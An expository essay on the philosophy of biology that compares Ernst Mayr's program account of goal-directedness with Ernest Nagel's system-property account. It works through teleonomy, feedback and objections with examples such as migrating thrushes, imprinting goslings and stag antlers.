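# Mayr's Program Account and Nagel's System-Property Account of Goal-Directedness

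## The problem Mayr and Nagel were trying to solve

A process is goal-directed when it tends toward a particular outcome rather than merely stopping somewhere. Biologists describe much of what living things do this way. They say, for example, that an embryo develops toward its adult form and that a bird migrates toward its winter range. In the second half of the twentieth century, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave rival accounts of what this tendency consists in. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when a program, meaning coded information inside the system, guides it toward its outcome. Nagel instead explained goal-directedness by how the whole system behaves and how its parts fit together, whatever the system is made of.

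Every autumn the wood thrush flies from the forests of the eastern United States to Central America. The Mississippi runs south from Minnesota to the Gulf of Mexico. Both journeys are long and bend around obstacles, and an observer can predict where each will end. Yet it sounds natural to say that the thrush flies south in order to escape the winter, and odd to say that the river runs south in order to reach the sea. Mayr (1992) used a migrating thrush and a river among his examples in *The Idea of Teleology*. He complained that some philosophers' definitions put the two in one class, because they required only that a process keep moving toward an endpoint under varying conditions.

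Every process governed by natural laws ends sooner or later. A rainstorm has an endpoint, but nothing in the storm aims at it. The thrush seems to have something more than an endpoint, and the problem is to say what that is without invoking anything a physicist would have to reject.

### Why goals troubled scientists

The thrush arrives weeks after it leaves. If its arrival in a warm place explains its departure, then a later event explains an earlier one, but causes come before their effects. In *Teleology*, Tugby gives the traditional complaint that the outcome would have to influence the present from the future. Philosophers call this backward causation, and hardly anyone believes that it occurs in nature.

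Tugby also replies that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and that a cutting that never happens cannot have caused anything. Likewise, if a storm kills the thrush over the Gulf of Mexico, the bird was still on its way to Central America, although it never arrived. So a statement about the bird's goal has to concern some fact about the bird during its flight. This resolves the paradox, but most of the later dispute is about what that fact is.

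Earlier vitalists, such as the embryologist Hans Driesch, held that living things owe their direction to a special force or principle that physics and chemistry cannot capture. Mayr conceded that when vitalists talked of goals, they brought untestable metaphysics into science. Many philosophers concluded that biologists should stop using the language of goals altogether, and tried to rephrase sentences like "the turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs". Mayr thought this went much too far, since it would also exclude the question of why turtles evolved to behave in this way, which has an ordinary causal answer.

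### Feedback and a new word

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow revived the subject with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They argued that teleology, the study of ends and purposes, had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people thought it required a cause to come later than its effect. In rejecting that idea, they said, scientists had also rejected the useful notion of purpose. The paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it.

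Rosenblueth and colleagues described an object by its inputs and outputs and left its internal structure aside. They called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. By this definition, a clock's behavior is not purposeful, even though the clock was designed to serve its owner's purposes, because its hands move toward no final condition. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in its own right because its behavior is directed to such a condition.

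Negative feedback guides such a torpedo. If it homes on the noise of a ship, its sensors measure the difference between its heading and the direction of the noise, the rudder turns to reduce that difference, and the sensors measure it again. If *x* is the present heading and *g* is the direction of the ship, the error is *g* − *x*. In the simplest case, the correction at each instant is a fixed multiple of the error, *k*(*g* − *x*). The correction depends only on values at that instant, not on the eventual hit, so nothing has to act backward in time.

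Feedback can also fail. If each correction overshoots and makes the next error larger, the machine swings more and more widely until it misses its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest, but it swings further and further as it brings a glass of water close to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

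Defining goal-directedness by feedback, though, excludes too many cases. A snake strikes at a frog so quickly that no signal from the frog could correct the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues were not quite consistent about such cases. They wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but then listed the strike as purposeful behavior without it. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior with feedback. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, adds the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The salmon is still heading for the stream, but it can't be receiving signals from a stream that no longer exists.

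It also seems to count too many things as goal-directed. A bar of hot iron cools at a rate roughly proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and its own, which is *k*(*g* − *x*) again, and nobody thinks the iron is trying to reach room temperature. The torpedo has a sensor and a rudder and the iron has neither, but these are differences in internal structure, which the 1943 method had set aside. Mayr's own objection was that feedback only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise. He thought goal-directed behavior was characterized by a mechanism that starts the pursuit.

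In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested a new term, "teleonomic", for end-directed systems, to make clear that recognizing an end "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011, *Teleonomy*). An efficient cause is one that produces its effect, as a push produces a movement. Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be free to describe the thrush as heading for Central America without claiming that Central America was pulling it there. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Pittendrigh later told Mayr in a letter that the 1943 paper had significantly affected his thinking.

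Hennig corrects this history by pointing out that Aristotle never held the view Pittendrigh attributed to him, and that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used "teleonomic" in much the same way in 1937. More important for readers of this literature, Hennig also observes that Pittendrigh used the word to describe a process, whatever its explanation, while Mayr applied it only to processes explained by the operation of a program. Two biologists who both call a migration teleonomic may therefore be claiming different things, since only one who follows Mayr is committed to there being a program.

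A goal is also different from a function, which is what a part or trait is for. A stag's antlers have a function, but, as Okasha notes, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers are not a process or an activity. A behavior's goal and function are usually the same, but they can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day as the light changes. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is constant light, as experimenters can establish with artificial lamps, while its function is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something such as escape from predators, but he accepts that a behavior can be directed at one thing and owe its evolutionary advantage to another.

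### Nagel's three views

In 1977 Nagel sorted the existing theories of goal-directedness into three kinds, which he called the intentional view, the program view and the system-property view. Each can be read as an attempt to explain, without appealing to backward causation, what is true of a system now that makes its later state a goal.

The intentional view models goal-directedness on a person who wants something and acts to get it. Because the intention comes before the act, the view does not require a future goal to cause present behavior. Nagel objected that the view is too narrow. People also attribute goals to organisms that cannot have intentions or beliefs, to subsystems inside organisms, and to inanimate systems, and a theory based on conscious purpose does not cover any of these.

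The philosopher Andrew Woodfield granted that the core idea of a goal involves wanting, but held that people extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. Nagel objected that this doesn't account for a tadpole's development into a frog, which he took to be a plain case of a goal-directed process. If some inner state of the tadpole represents the future frog, it is presumably a complex arrangement of genetic material. Nagel could see no useful sense in which such an arrangement resembles a desire or a belief, and an analogy broad enough to include it would be uninformative.

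Okasha finds Nagel's argument convincing, since the growth of a body is not much like the deliberate pursuit of an aim, but it does not address a more sceptical version of the idea. Perhaps people call the tadpole's development goal-directed only because it reminds them of someone pursuing a goal. In that case, the likeness explains why we talk this way, but we learn little about tadpoles from it. Mayr also rejected the intentional view. He avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when he wrote about the programmed behavior of animals and plants, because he thought they raised irrelevant questions about human psychology.

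On the program view, which is essentially Mayr's, the present fact is a set of coded instructions that the system already contains. On the system-property view, which Nagel defended, it is the organization of the system's parts. The signs of the right organization are plasticity (the system can reach the goal state by different routes), persistence (it makes up for disturbances) and orthogonality (the variables involved are independent of one another in a way that simple physical processes do not allow). This view comes from the 1943 paper and the work of Gerd Sommerhoff. In 1950 Sommerhoff had looked for a single account that covered human agents, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems, and Nagel approved of that aim.

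### The exchange and its aims

Both men published on the question in 1961. Nagel devoted a chapter of his book *The Structure of Science* to biology, and Mayr, in an essay called "Cause and Effect in Biology", adopted Pittendrigh's word "teleonomic" and tied it to programs. Mayr (1974) gave the full version of his theory in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*. Nahas reports that Mayr considered the problem of teleology solved and gave much of the credit to cybernetics, the science of control and communication that had grown from the 1943 paper. Nagel replied in his John Dewey Lectures at Columbia University in March 1977. Mayr's answer appeared in 1992, seven years after Nagel's death.

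Mayr and Nagel wanted different things from a definition. Nagel was arguing against the claim that biology needs its own logic of explanation. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, by his former student Suppes (2012), is the best short account of his case. Nagel denied that explaining things by their ends sets biology apart in principle, though he did not dispute that biologists do this far more often than physicists, or that they are right to. Physicists can also state classical mechanics in language that sounds teleological, using extremal principles, on which a system follows the path that makes some quantity as small as possible (or at least stationary). Nagel also pointed out that before Newton, people considered the fall of a stone and the rise of smoke goal-directed, and that they stopped doing so because physics improved. In 1961 he called it an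 open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes has any objective basis. By 1977, on Okasha's reading, both he and Mayr assumed that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world, and that the clear cases are known well enough to test a definition against.

Mayr wanted to defend the view that truly goal-directed processes occur only in living nature. He accused philosophers trained on logic and physics, Nagel prominent among them, of writing about teleology while ignoring what biologists had found out. But he also opposed vital forces as firmly as Nagel did. The program let him hold both positions because it is material and exists before the process begins, so that the goal "does not lie in the future, but is coded in the program". The thrush that leaves in autumn is acting on a program it already carries, while the river has no such program.

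Because their aims differ, Mayr and Nagel can judge the same definition of goal-directedness differently. If a definition covers a machine as well as a bird, Nagel can count that in its favor, because it shows that biology and engineering use the same form of explanation. Mayr would want to know whether the definition had missed what is special about the bird. Some of their disagreements are therefore about what a definition is for, and more facts about the machine would not settle them.

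Applying the two accounts to a new case, such as a bird, a thermostat or a trained neural network, raises several questions. The first are whether the thing is a process at all and whether natural laws alone could account for where it ends. Mayr's account also requires a program, so one has to ask where it is and whether it existed before the process started. Nagel's account requires evidence that the system reaches the same state from different starting points, that it recovers when disturbed, and that the variables responsible are independent rather than tied together by a physical law. One must also determine which outcome is the goal, since a process can reach several at once. The thrush's flight, for example, ends in a warm place with food, far from the snow and in a particular stretch of forest.

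## Sorting a case by Mayr's categories

Mayr published a list of classes rather than a procedure, but his definitions suggest an order in which to apply them. Someone with a particular case can ask four questions:

1. Is it a process or a static feature? A static feature that natural selection has produced, such as an organ, is an adapted feature and has no goal.
2. If it is a process, do natural laws alone account for where it ends? Then it is teleomatic.
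3. Does a program lead it to its end? Then it is teleonomic.
4. Does the organism plan the outcome? Then it is purposive behavior, a class that Mayr added late.

Mayr also listed cosmic teleology, the supposed drive of nature as a whole toward perfection, but only to say that it does not exist.

### Static features

People say that the eye is for seeing, and philosophers long called such organs teleological systems. Mayr objected that "teleological" does not suit something that isn't moving toward anything. He also disliked the term's origin in natural theology, whose followers believed that God had given each part its use. On Darwin's account, organs became useful without anything seeking that usefulness, because individuals with worse versions left fewer offspring. Biologists recognize the usefulness afterward.

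An organ and its activity belong to different categories. Mayr called adapted features "executive organs" for teleonomic programs. The thrush's wings are adapted features, and the migration they carry out is a teleonomic process. In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in October 1997, Mayr gave the heart as an example of a feature that involves no movement. The heart does beat, but beating is a process, so he presumably meant the organ as a structure.

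One can still ask what an organ is for. William Harvey said that wondering why there were valves in the veins had led him to the circulation of the blood. The valves let blood through in only one direction, which suggested that it travels in a circuit. Mayr thought such questions had led to many discoveries in physiology.

### Endpoints without goals

A teleomatic process reaches its end automatically. In Mayr's examples, it stops either when its potential is used up or when something blocks it. A hot iron bar's potential is the difference in temperature between the bar and the room, so the bar cools until that difference is gone. A falling stone stops when it hits something. A river flowing into the ocean is also teleomatic. The endpoint of each process is just where it stops. A goal, for Mayr, is an outcome already specified when the process starts, as a fertilized egg's program specifies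 the adult.

Mayr suggested that the question "what for?" is out of place for teleomatic processes. For example, it makes no sense to ask for what purpose lightning struck a particular tree. This test works for lightning, but it is a poor guide to doubtful cases, because people disagree about whether the question makes sense in those cases.

Everything in an organism obeys natural laws, including, as Mayr insisted, every chemical step in carrying out a program. A process is teleomatic when those laws and the ordinary properties of the materials explain its endpoint without any mention of instructions. In practice, then, deciding whether "natural laws alone" explain an endpoint also requires looking for a program.

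Radioactive decay is a difficult case for this distinction. Mayr described teleomatic processes as regulated by external forces or conditions, but a uranium nucleus decays because of its own structure, without an outside push. Nagel raised decay as an objection to Mayr, who reports the argument as the same one the German philosopher Eve-Marie Engels made about a stone. According to this argument, because we can predict that a released stone will fall, we may as well say that it is programmed to fall, and the difference between teleomatic and teleonomic processes disappears.

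Mayr replied that predictability does not make something a program. Any piece of uranium decays by the same laws as any other, while programs are highly specific and often unique. He added that if a stone falls in the mountains and kills someone, Engels would have to say that it was programmed to kill. This last argument is weak, because Engels could answer that the stone is programmed only to fall and that the death is an accident, just as it would be an accident if a migrating thrush flew into a window.

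The argument from uniformity is better, but it needs revising, because two copies of one program are also alike. More importantly, DNA can carry a different sequence and still be DNA, and a different sequence would produce a different animal. Nobody can give a uranium-238 nucleus different instructions and still have uranium-238. The way uranium decays follows from its being uranium, whereas the thrush's route depends on the particular sequence its DNA carries.

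### What "in order to" adds

A teleonomic process is one that a program guides to its endpoint. The endpoint may be a structure, as when an embryo develops into an adult, a place, as in migration, or an act, as when a male turkey's courtship of a hen ends in mating. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006), a summary of Mayr's 1974 paper, gives a beaver building a dam as another example.

Mayr did not count everything a body does as goal-directed. He thought that a program closes the eyelid when something approaches the eye, but he suspected that the knee jerk, which doctors produce by tapping below the kneecap, is an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sounds of a beating heart.

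Mayr defended the sentence "the wood thrush migrates to warmer climates in order to escape the winter". If we replace "in order to escape" with "and thereby escapes", the new sentence would be true even of a thrush that a storm had carried south by chance. The original also means that the escape is no coincidence. The bird has a program that takes it south, and the program exists because thrushes that left before winter had more surviving offspring than those that stayed.

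The phrase therefore combines a claim about the bird's program with a claim about its ancestors, and the two need different evidence. The program might contain only a compass direction and a rough distance. Winter would then help explain why the program evolved, even though the program itself would contain nothing about winter.

Mayr also changed what the teleonomic class includes. In 1974, according to MacNeill, he allowed that machines could behave teleonomically. By 1992 he considered human artifacts only analogs of teleonomic systems, and *What Makes Biology Unique?* (Mayr 2004) required an "evolved program". In 1992 he wrote that the term "teleonomic" deals strictly with proximate causes, the mechanisms at work in the individual, but in 2004 he wrote that it deals strictly with ultimate causes, which lie in evolutionary history. Whether a guided missile is teleonomic in Mayr's sense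 therefore depends on which version of his account one uses.

### Planning and cosmic purpose

Mayr's list of categories also grew. Hennig finds three kinds of process in the 1974 paper: teleomatic, teleonomic and teleological, where "teleological" covers several sorts of bad metaphysics. Mayr reprinted that paper in a 1988 book, with changes that Hulswit (1996) describes as minor in *Teleology: A Peircean Critique of Ernst Mayr's Theory*. In 1992 Mayr said that he had distinguished four categories in the 1974 paper: teleomatic processes, teleonomic processes, adapted features and cosmic teleology. That list had no separate category for deliberate purpose. By the 1997 interview he had added a fifth, purposive behavior.

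Mayr's early usage was looser. In a passage from his 1961 essay circulated on the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), he called the development or behavior of an individual "purposive." He later avoided the word, and in the interview he admitted that he had ignored purposive activity because it bothered him and because he took it to be strictly human. Research on animal behavior changed his mind, and in 2004 he called the omission a mistake. His examples were jays that bury acorns and pine seeds in autumn and find them again at the end of winter, and lionesses that split into two groups, one of which moves behind the prey to cut off its escape.

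The border between purposive and teleonomic behavior is unclear. In 2004 Mayr wrote that each of the five classes is fundamentally different from the others and needs an entirely different explanation. But he had said in the interview that the genetic program is always involved in some way when a living organism acts toward a goal, which must include the lionesses. The most workable reading is that purposive behavior is teleonomic behavior in which the animal also plans. If so, the jays are a doubtful example, since a bird could bury seeds every autumn by inherited routine. The lionesses are a better example because the groups have to position themselves around a particular animal.

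The case against cosmic teleology was empirical. Many early evolutionists believed in orthogenesis, the theory that an inner drive pushes lineages in a fixed direction. When biologists studied the fossil record more carefully in the 1940s, they did not find the perfect straight-line series the theory required, and they knew of no genetic mechanism that could produce them.

### Why evolution has no goal

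Natural selection produced the programs that guide organisms, but Mayr denied throughout his career that selection itself has a goal. Selection acts on the individuals of one generation, under the conditions of their time, and starts afresh with the next. Evolution changes direction because conditions change, and it often leads to a dead end.

Biologists sometimes write that species evolved barriers to interbreeding to protect their genetic integrity. Mayr took this to mean only that individuals that avoided mating with other species had more offspring than those that did not. He thought natural selection at best resembles what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called "finious" processes, which tend toward a final state. Mayr counted most finious processes as teleomatic.

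The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala disagreed in a 1970 paper that both Mayr and Nagel had read in draft. Ayala granted that evolution does not aim at particular organisms, but held that it is directed toward producing DNA that improves a population's reproductive fitness in its environment. Mayr answered that survival and reproductive success are too general to be goals. He argued that if such general outcomes counted as goals, extinction would be the goal of every evolutionary line, since 99.9% of them have died out.

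Hulswit defends Ayala by arguing that goals are always general to some degree. Someone who wants an apple pie wants a certain kind of pie, not a particular one. Hulswit also argues that extinction is not a fair comparison because, unlike reproductive success, it cannot explain how a lineage developed. Both points seem right, and Mayr should not have relied on generality. His own definition gives him a stronger argument. It requires a program that specifies the goal before the process starts, and nobody has found one for evolution, which is enough to show that evolution is not teleonomic. One could still say that evolution has a goal in Peirce's much broader sense, but in that sense so does a gas spreading through a room.

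### Objections to the scheme

For Peirce, a final cause is a general type of outcome that a process tends to bring about, not a future event that acts on the present. The signs that a process has a final cause are that it can reach its outcome by different routes and that it is irreversible. On this view, every natural process is teleological to some degree. Hulswit concludes that Mayr was wrong to divide natural processes into those that are goal-directed and those that only seem to be.

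Much of Hulswit's case concerns the features Mayr used to describe teleomatic processes. Mayr called these processes automatic, but running a program is also automatic, and Mayr himself called teleonomic explanations "strictly causal and mechanistic". He said these processes stop at an external obstacle, but whether the ground is external to a falling stone depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. He also said they stop when they have used up their potential, but so does an athlete who runs a race as fast as possible. Hulswit's objections show that these features describe typical teleomatic processes but should not be used as tests for them.

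Hulswit's objection to the program itself is less successful. The law of gravity fits Mayr's definition of a program only if one leaves out the words "coded or prearranged information", so that a program is anything that controls a process and leads it toward an end. Hulswit also observes that different materials can carry the same information, and that one material can carry different information. This helps Mayr, because the law of gravity can't be varied in this way for one particular stone. Hulswit fairly complains that Mayr never made clear what "coded information" means, and this defense of Mayr is only as strong as the account one can give of that term.

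Hennig raises the related problem that the genes regulating a bone's growth are inside the organism but not in any clear sense inside the process of growth. If teleomatic processes are those with external causes, bone growth is both teleomatic and teleonomic. Mayr can avoid this problem by no longer appealing to external forces, as he should have done for uranium, and relying on the program alone.

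Hennig also objects that different causes do not make different kinds of goal-directedness. A real heart and an artificial one have the same function, although they have it for different reasons. Mayr can answer this objection for the cooling iron, because he thought it had no goal at all. He would find it harder to explain why a thrush and a planning lioness should be goal-directed in different senses, rather than in the same sense for different reasons.

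Hennig's most practical objection is that Mayr built an explanation into a description. If "teleonomic" means "goal-directed because of a program", nobody can discover that a teleonomic process lacks a program. They can only decide that the process was not teleonomic. The best remedy is to describe the case in neutral terms first. One can establish that thrushes from many forests reach the same region, and then ask whether a program explains this, so that the answer could be no. But Mayr's scheme would also need an independent way of recognizing goal-directedness, such as Nagel's criteria.

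### A stag's antlers

A red deer stag grows new antlers every spring and summer, fights with them in autumn, and sheds them around the end of winter. The finished antler is dead bone by October, and it counts as an adapted feature under Mayr's definitions.

The antler's growth is a process. The general laws of chemistry explain why the minerals harden, but not why the antler branches in the pattern typical of red deer or why a similar pattern returns the following year. This suggests that a program controls the growth, making it a teleonomic process that ends in a structure. The half-grown antler in June is harder to classify because it is already a structure but is still growing. Mayr added to the difficulty by suggesting that each stage of development acts as a kind of program for the next. We can resolve this by sorting descriptions rather than objects. The shape of the antler on a given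 day is a feature, and its lengthening over the month is a process.

The antler's activity in the fight is teleonomic, and its endpoint is presumably the rival's retreat. If observers could show that the stag had planned its attack, the fight would also count as purposive. If a branch of the antler snaps, the break is teleomatic, because the force of the blow and the strength of the bone account for it. Shedding combines two classes, though it looks like one event. Cells dissolve the bone at the antler's base, which is teleonomic, and then the antler drops to the ground, which is teleomatic.

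The evolution of antlers belongs in none of Mayr's goal-directed classes. Supporters of orthogenesis attributed the enormous antlers of the extinct Irish elk to an inner drive that kept enlarging them past the point of usefulness. Mayr noted that some seemingly excessive structures can be explained more simply by allometric growth, in which one part grows at a different rate from the rest of the body. If larger deer grow disproportionately large antlers, selection for body size alone could have enlarged the elk's antlers.

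## Checking whether a program guides the process

To call the growth of an antler teleonomic is to assume that a program controls it, and anyone who wants to check this has to know what a program is. In 1992 Mayr defined it as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. Together with his remarks on the definition, this yields five questions:

1. Is the supposed program something material?
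2. Did it exist before the process began?
3. Does it hold coded or prearranged information?
4. Does that information control the process?
5. Does it include both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint?

The first two requirements avoid backward causation, but they exclude very little. A stone meets both requirements because it is material and exists before it falls, so the other questions have to rule out most of the processes that no program guides.

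One could test whether a supposed program controls a process by changing the information, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the process ends differently. A tide table would fail this test. It contains information about the tides but doesn't control them, since changing the listed time of high water doesn't change when high water occurs. Mayr did not describe such a test, but his use of the word "controls" seems to require one.

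Mayr said that a program is a set of instructions, not a description of a situation. Few people could bake a cake from a photograph of one, while many recipes give the steps without a photograph. Mayr's program has to contain the equivalent of both the recipe and the photograph, which is a demanding requirement.

The definition is also circular, because Mayr explained goal-directedness by programs and then used the word "goal" to explain what a program is. *The Teleological Program* (Vitale 2021) compares Mayr's successive versions and quotes the one from 1974, in which the information leads a process "toward a given end". This older wording is better, provided that an end can be any outcome, because one can then look for a program without first deciding that the process has a goal.

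### Closed, open and somatic programs

Soon after hatching, a gosling begins to follow a moving object, normally its mother. It inherits the tendency to follow, but it learns which object to follow in its first hours, and it may follow a person if it meets one first. Mayr used this kind of learning, called imprinting, to illustrate an open program, which has room for information that the animal acquires during its life. He thought that open programs control most behavior in higher animals. In a closed program, the DNA contains the complete instructions, and Mayr believed that this was true of most instincts in insects and lower invertebrates. He saw exceptions, such as solitary wasps, which have to learn where their nests are.

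Mayr attributed a male turkey's display to a hen to a somatic program, meaning one that is laid down in the body, in this case in the central nervous system. The turkey's genes guided the building of that program as he developed, but it now operates independently of them. A check for the program should therefore examine the nervous system, because a brain injury could abolish the display and leave every gene intact.

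Mayr's kinds of program can overlap, because "closed" and "open" describe where the information came from, while "somatic" describes where it is now. The gosling's program is open, and once the bird has learned whom to follow, the program is presumably somatic too, since what it learned must be somewhere in the brain.

Mayr applied the term "somatic program" very broadly. The embryos of land vertebrates form gill arches, although the adults never have gills. Mayr suggested that the arches are somatic programs for the next stage of development, and that natural selection has not removed them because later stages would fail without them. That may well be why they persist, but it doesn't make them programs. The walls of a house must be up before the roof can go on, yet they are not a program for the roof. Mayr also suggested that the organs that carry out programs might themselves be somatic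 programs. If a thrush's wings are a program for flying, the word "program" no longer distinguishes instructions from the machinery that carries them out, and question 3 excludes nothing. It seems wiser to accept the turkey example as a somatic program but not the thrush's wings.

Open programs also complicate question 2, because whether the program came first depends on which process is meant. The gosling learns to recognize its mother after it hatches, so the complete program already exists when it follows her across a field on its tenth day. If the process is the whole course of the gosling's attachment, only the inherited part of the program existed beforehand.

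### Why feedback is not enough for Mayr

Junger (1993), in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, reproduces two examples Mayr used to support his objection to the 1943 theory. The person who sets a thermostat, not the thermostat itself, determines the temperature of a house. Similarly, a naval officer, not the torpedo, determines which ship it will be fired at and when. Mayr concluded that feedback devices merely help carry out a program, and that the essential thing is whatever initiates the behavior.

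"Initiates" covers both choosing the goal and starting the process. The officer does both when he chooses the target and starts the attack, but one can happen without the other. Someone who switches on the heating at the mains starts the process without choosing a temperature. A goose that walks away starts her gosling's pursuit, but the gosling's program makes it approach her rather than flee. For Mayr's purposes, fixing the goal matters more than starting the process, because his whole answer to backward causation was that the goal is coded in advance.

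Mayr accepted that feedback matters. A developing embryo is always in danger of going off course, and he credited the biologist Conrad Waddington with showing how many corrective devices keep it on track. Mayr thought a program has to allow for disturbances from inside and outside the body. So on his account, someone who finds feedback in a system must still ask what fixed the value that the feedback restores.

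In Nahas's reading, the genome plays the role of the person who sets the thermostat. The comparison is imperfect, because the person is outside the heating system and the genome is part of the animal. But Mayr could not rely much on that difference, because the object a gosling follows also comes from outside it, and he still counted this behavior as teleonomic.

### Whether the origin of a program matters

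Two statements in Mayr's 1992 paper seem to conflict. He wrote that each program "is the result of natural selection", and two pages later that a program's origin is "quite irrelevant for its definition". He had taken the second position before. When the philosopher David Hull called his definition historical, Mayr answered, in a passage that Junger includes, that history makes no difference to whether a process is teleonomic, and that the program might have come from slow selection, individual learning, or a single lucky mutation. In 1974, as Nahas notes, he called the origin of a program "an entirely independent matter" and warned against mixing it with how the program works now.

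The two statements are compatible if one is a definition and the other a fact about organisms. Every horse had a mother, but a zoologist can recognize a horse without knowing anything about its mother. Similarly, natural selection may have produced every inherited program without being part of the definition of "program".

A drawback of this reading is that none of the five questions concerns natural selection. A program that an engineer wrote would therefore be as eligible as one that evolved, and perhaps so would one that came from training a neural network. Mayr later excluded such cases by requiring an "evolved program", which makes origin part of the definition.

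Suppose a mutation gives one thrush a new heritable heading that happens to lead to a good place to spend the winter. If a program's origin is irrelevant, the bird's first flight along the new route is already teleonomic. If the program must have evolved by selection, the first flight apparently does not qualify, but the same flight by the bird's distant descendants will, even if their nervous systems work in exactly the same way. This result is awkward for Mayr, who said that "teleonomic" concerns the mechanisms at work in the individual. The version of his account that ignores origin fits his aims better, though ancestry is still needed to explain why thrushes have the program.

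### Mayr's retreat on machines

In his 1961 essay, as he later reprinted it, Mayr counted a programmed computer as an "individual" that could act purposefully. He said the same of a pair of breeding birds whose joint behavior follows, so to speak, a single program. He held that an animal's action, so far as it depended on the genetic code, was neither more nor less purposive than a computer's.

Mayr went further in 1974, when, as Vitale quotes him, he deliberately defined "program" to avoid separating organisms from man-made machines. His simplest example was the weight inside a loaded die, which makes the die likely to land on a chosen number. He also included a clock built to strike on the hour. A torpedo could behave teleonomically too, though Nahas points out that Mayr denied this of a torpedo in storage, since it is not doing anything.

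In 1992, after critics had objected, Mayr demoted artifacts to "only analogs" because, he said, truly teleonomic activities depend on having a program. Yet in the same paper he claimed a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists, and asked whether anyone could explain a computer without mentioning information and instruction. Vitale finds this contradictory, which seems right, since Mayr had taken the idea of a program from computers and could not then exclude them for lacking one.

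Mayr would have had good reason to drop the loaded die as an example of a program. Its weight is prearranged, and moving the weight would favor a different number, but the die contains nothing that corresponds to instructions for using a blueprint. The rest of the process depends on gravity and the die's shape. This argument doesn't apply to computers, because they do follow instructions.

Perhaps Mayr's real reason was that a machine's goals belong to the people who made it. Nahas sees something like this behind the thermostat example, namely the old distinction between a purpose a thing has in its own right and one a maker or user gives it. An axe is for chopping wood only because people want wood chopped. The distinction is important, but it concerns where the goal came from. Mayr had said that a program's origin was irrelevant, so he could exclude programmed machines only by retracting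 that claim.

### Nagel's objections

In 1977 Nagel gave several reasons why the system-property view did not need programs, some of which Suppes lists in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. The most general was that people do not normally mention programs when they define goal-directed processes, and their definitions do not seem to be missing anything.

Nagel offered the knee jerk as a counterexample to Mayr's account. He thought that a program controls it but that it is not goal-directed, because it lacks persistence. The leg kicks once, whatever happens next. Mayr replied that many reflexes are teleonomic, though he doubted that the knee jerk was one of them. He cited the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that nobody can really understand a reflex without knowing its aim.

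That reply does not fully answer the objection. The nerves behind the knee jerk and those that close the eyelid both develop under the control of genes, so if one reflex has a program, the other seems to have one too. Mayr separates them because blinking is useful and the kick is not, but usefulness is not among the five questions. He would have done better to question the example. The doctor's tap stretches a muscle in the thigh, and the muscle contracts in response. When a person is standing, the same response helps to keep the knee from buckling. The reflex therefore does resist a disturbance when the leg is under a load, and both men may have been misled by the sight of a seated patient whose leg has nothing to hold up.

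Nagel also objected to open programs. He granted that the general idea was clear enough, but thought it hard or even impossible to tell open and closed programs apart in practice. An experimenter can make some progress by varying the young animal's surroundings. Goslings need warmth as well as something to follow. A gosling that gets too cold will follow nothing, but small changes in temperature do not affect which object it follows. That depends on which object it meets first. One could therefore call a program open where the surroundings help to select the outcome, and closed where they only keep the process going.

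Some cases remain unclear. In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg develops into a male or a female, yet it would be odd to say that the egg had acquired information in the way a gosling does. Nagel was right that the boundary between open and closed programs is vague, but this does little to weaken Mayr's account, because Mayr counted both kinds as teleonomic. Vitale's further claim that open programs have no counterpart in computing is mistaken, since any program that stores what its user types and acts on it later is open in Mayr's sense.

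Looking for information is a better way to check whether a program guides a process than asking whether the process is automatic. As Okasha reports the argument against Mayr, he denied that automatic processes have goals but wanted to include clocks, which run automatically. Mayr later backed away from including machines, which removed the clock as a counterexample, but the difficulty remains because an insect with a closed program may behave just as automatically. Many old striking clocks contain a notched wheel that holds the relevant information. A lever drops into each notch and stops the hammer, so the spacing of the notches determines that the clock strikes three times at three o'clock. A clockmaker could cut the notches differently and get a different sequence from the same weights under the same gravity, whereas a falling stone has no part that anyone could recut in this way.

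Nagel's main objection, according to Okasha, is that people reliably judge that processes such as a bird's flight or an embryo's growth have goals, even though nobody can see the program that controls them. Their judgment must therefore rest on something else, which Nagel took to be the behavior itself. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed that we attribute goals to behavior without being able to examine a program inside.

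Okasha answers that how we tell whether something has a property is different from what having the property consists in. People recognized gold by its color and weight long before anyone knew that its atoms have 79 protons, which is what makes it gold. Likewise, we may recognize goal-directedness by watching a process, and it may still consist in control by a program. Nagel's objection therefore fails as an argument against Mayr's definition, though it still gives some reason for care in applying the definition.

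Mayr admitted in 1992 that biologists infer that a program exists from what its bearer does. He added that they knew too little about the molecular details to say much more than that such programs are innate or partly innate. This invites a circular argument, in which someone sees thrushes arrive in Central America, infers that they have a program, and then cites the program to explain the arrival. Avoiding the circle requires evidence other than the arrival. If hand-reared birds that had never met an experienced adult still set off in the usual direction, they could not have learned the route from others. If birds whose parents came from two populations with different routes set off in an intermediate direction, that would point more specifically to something inherited.

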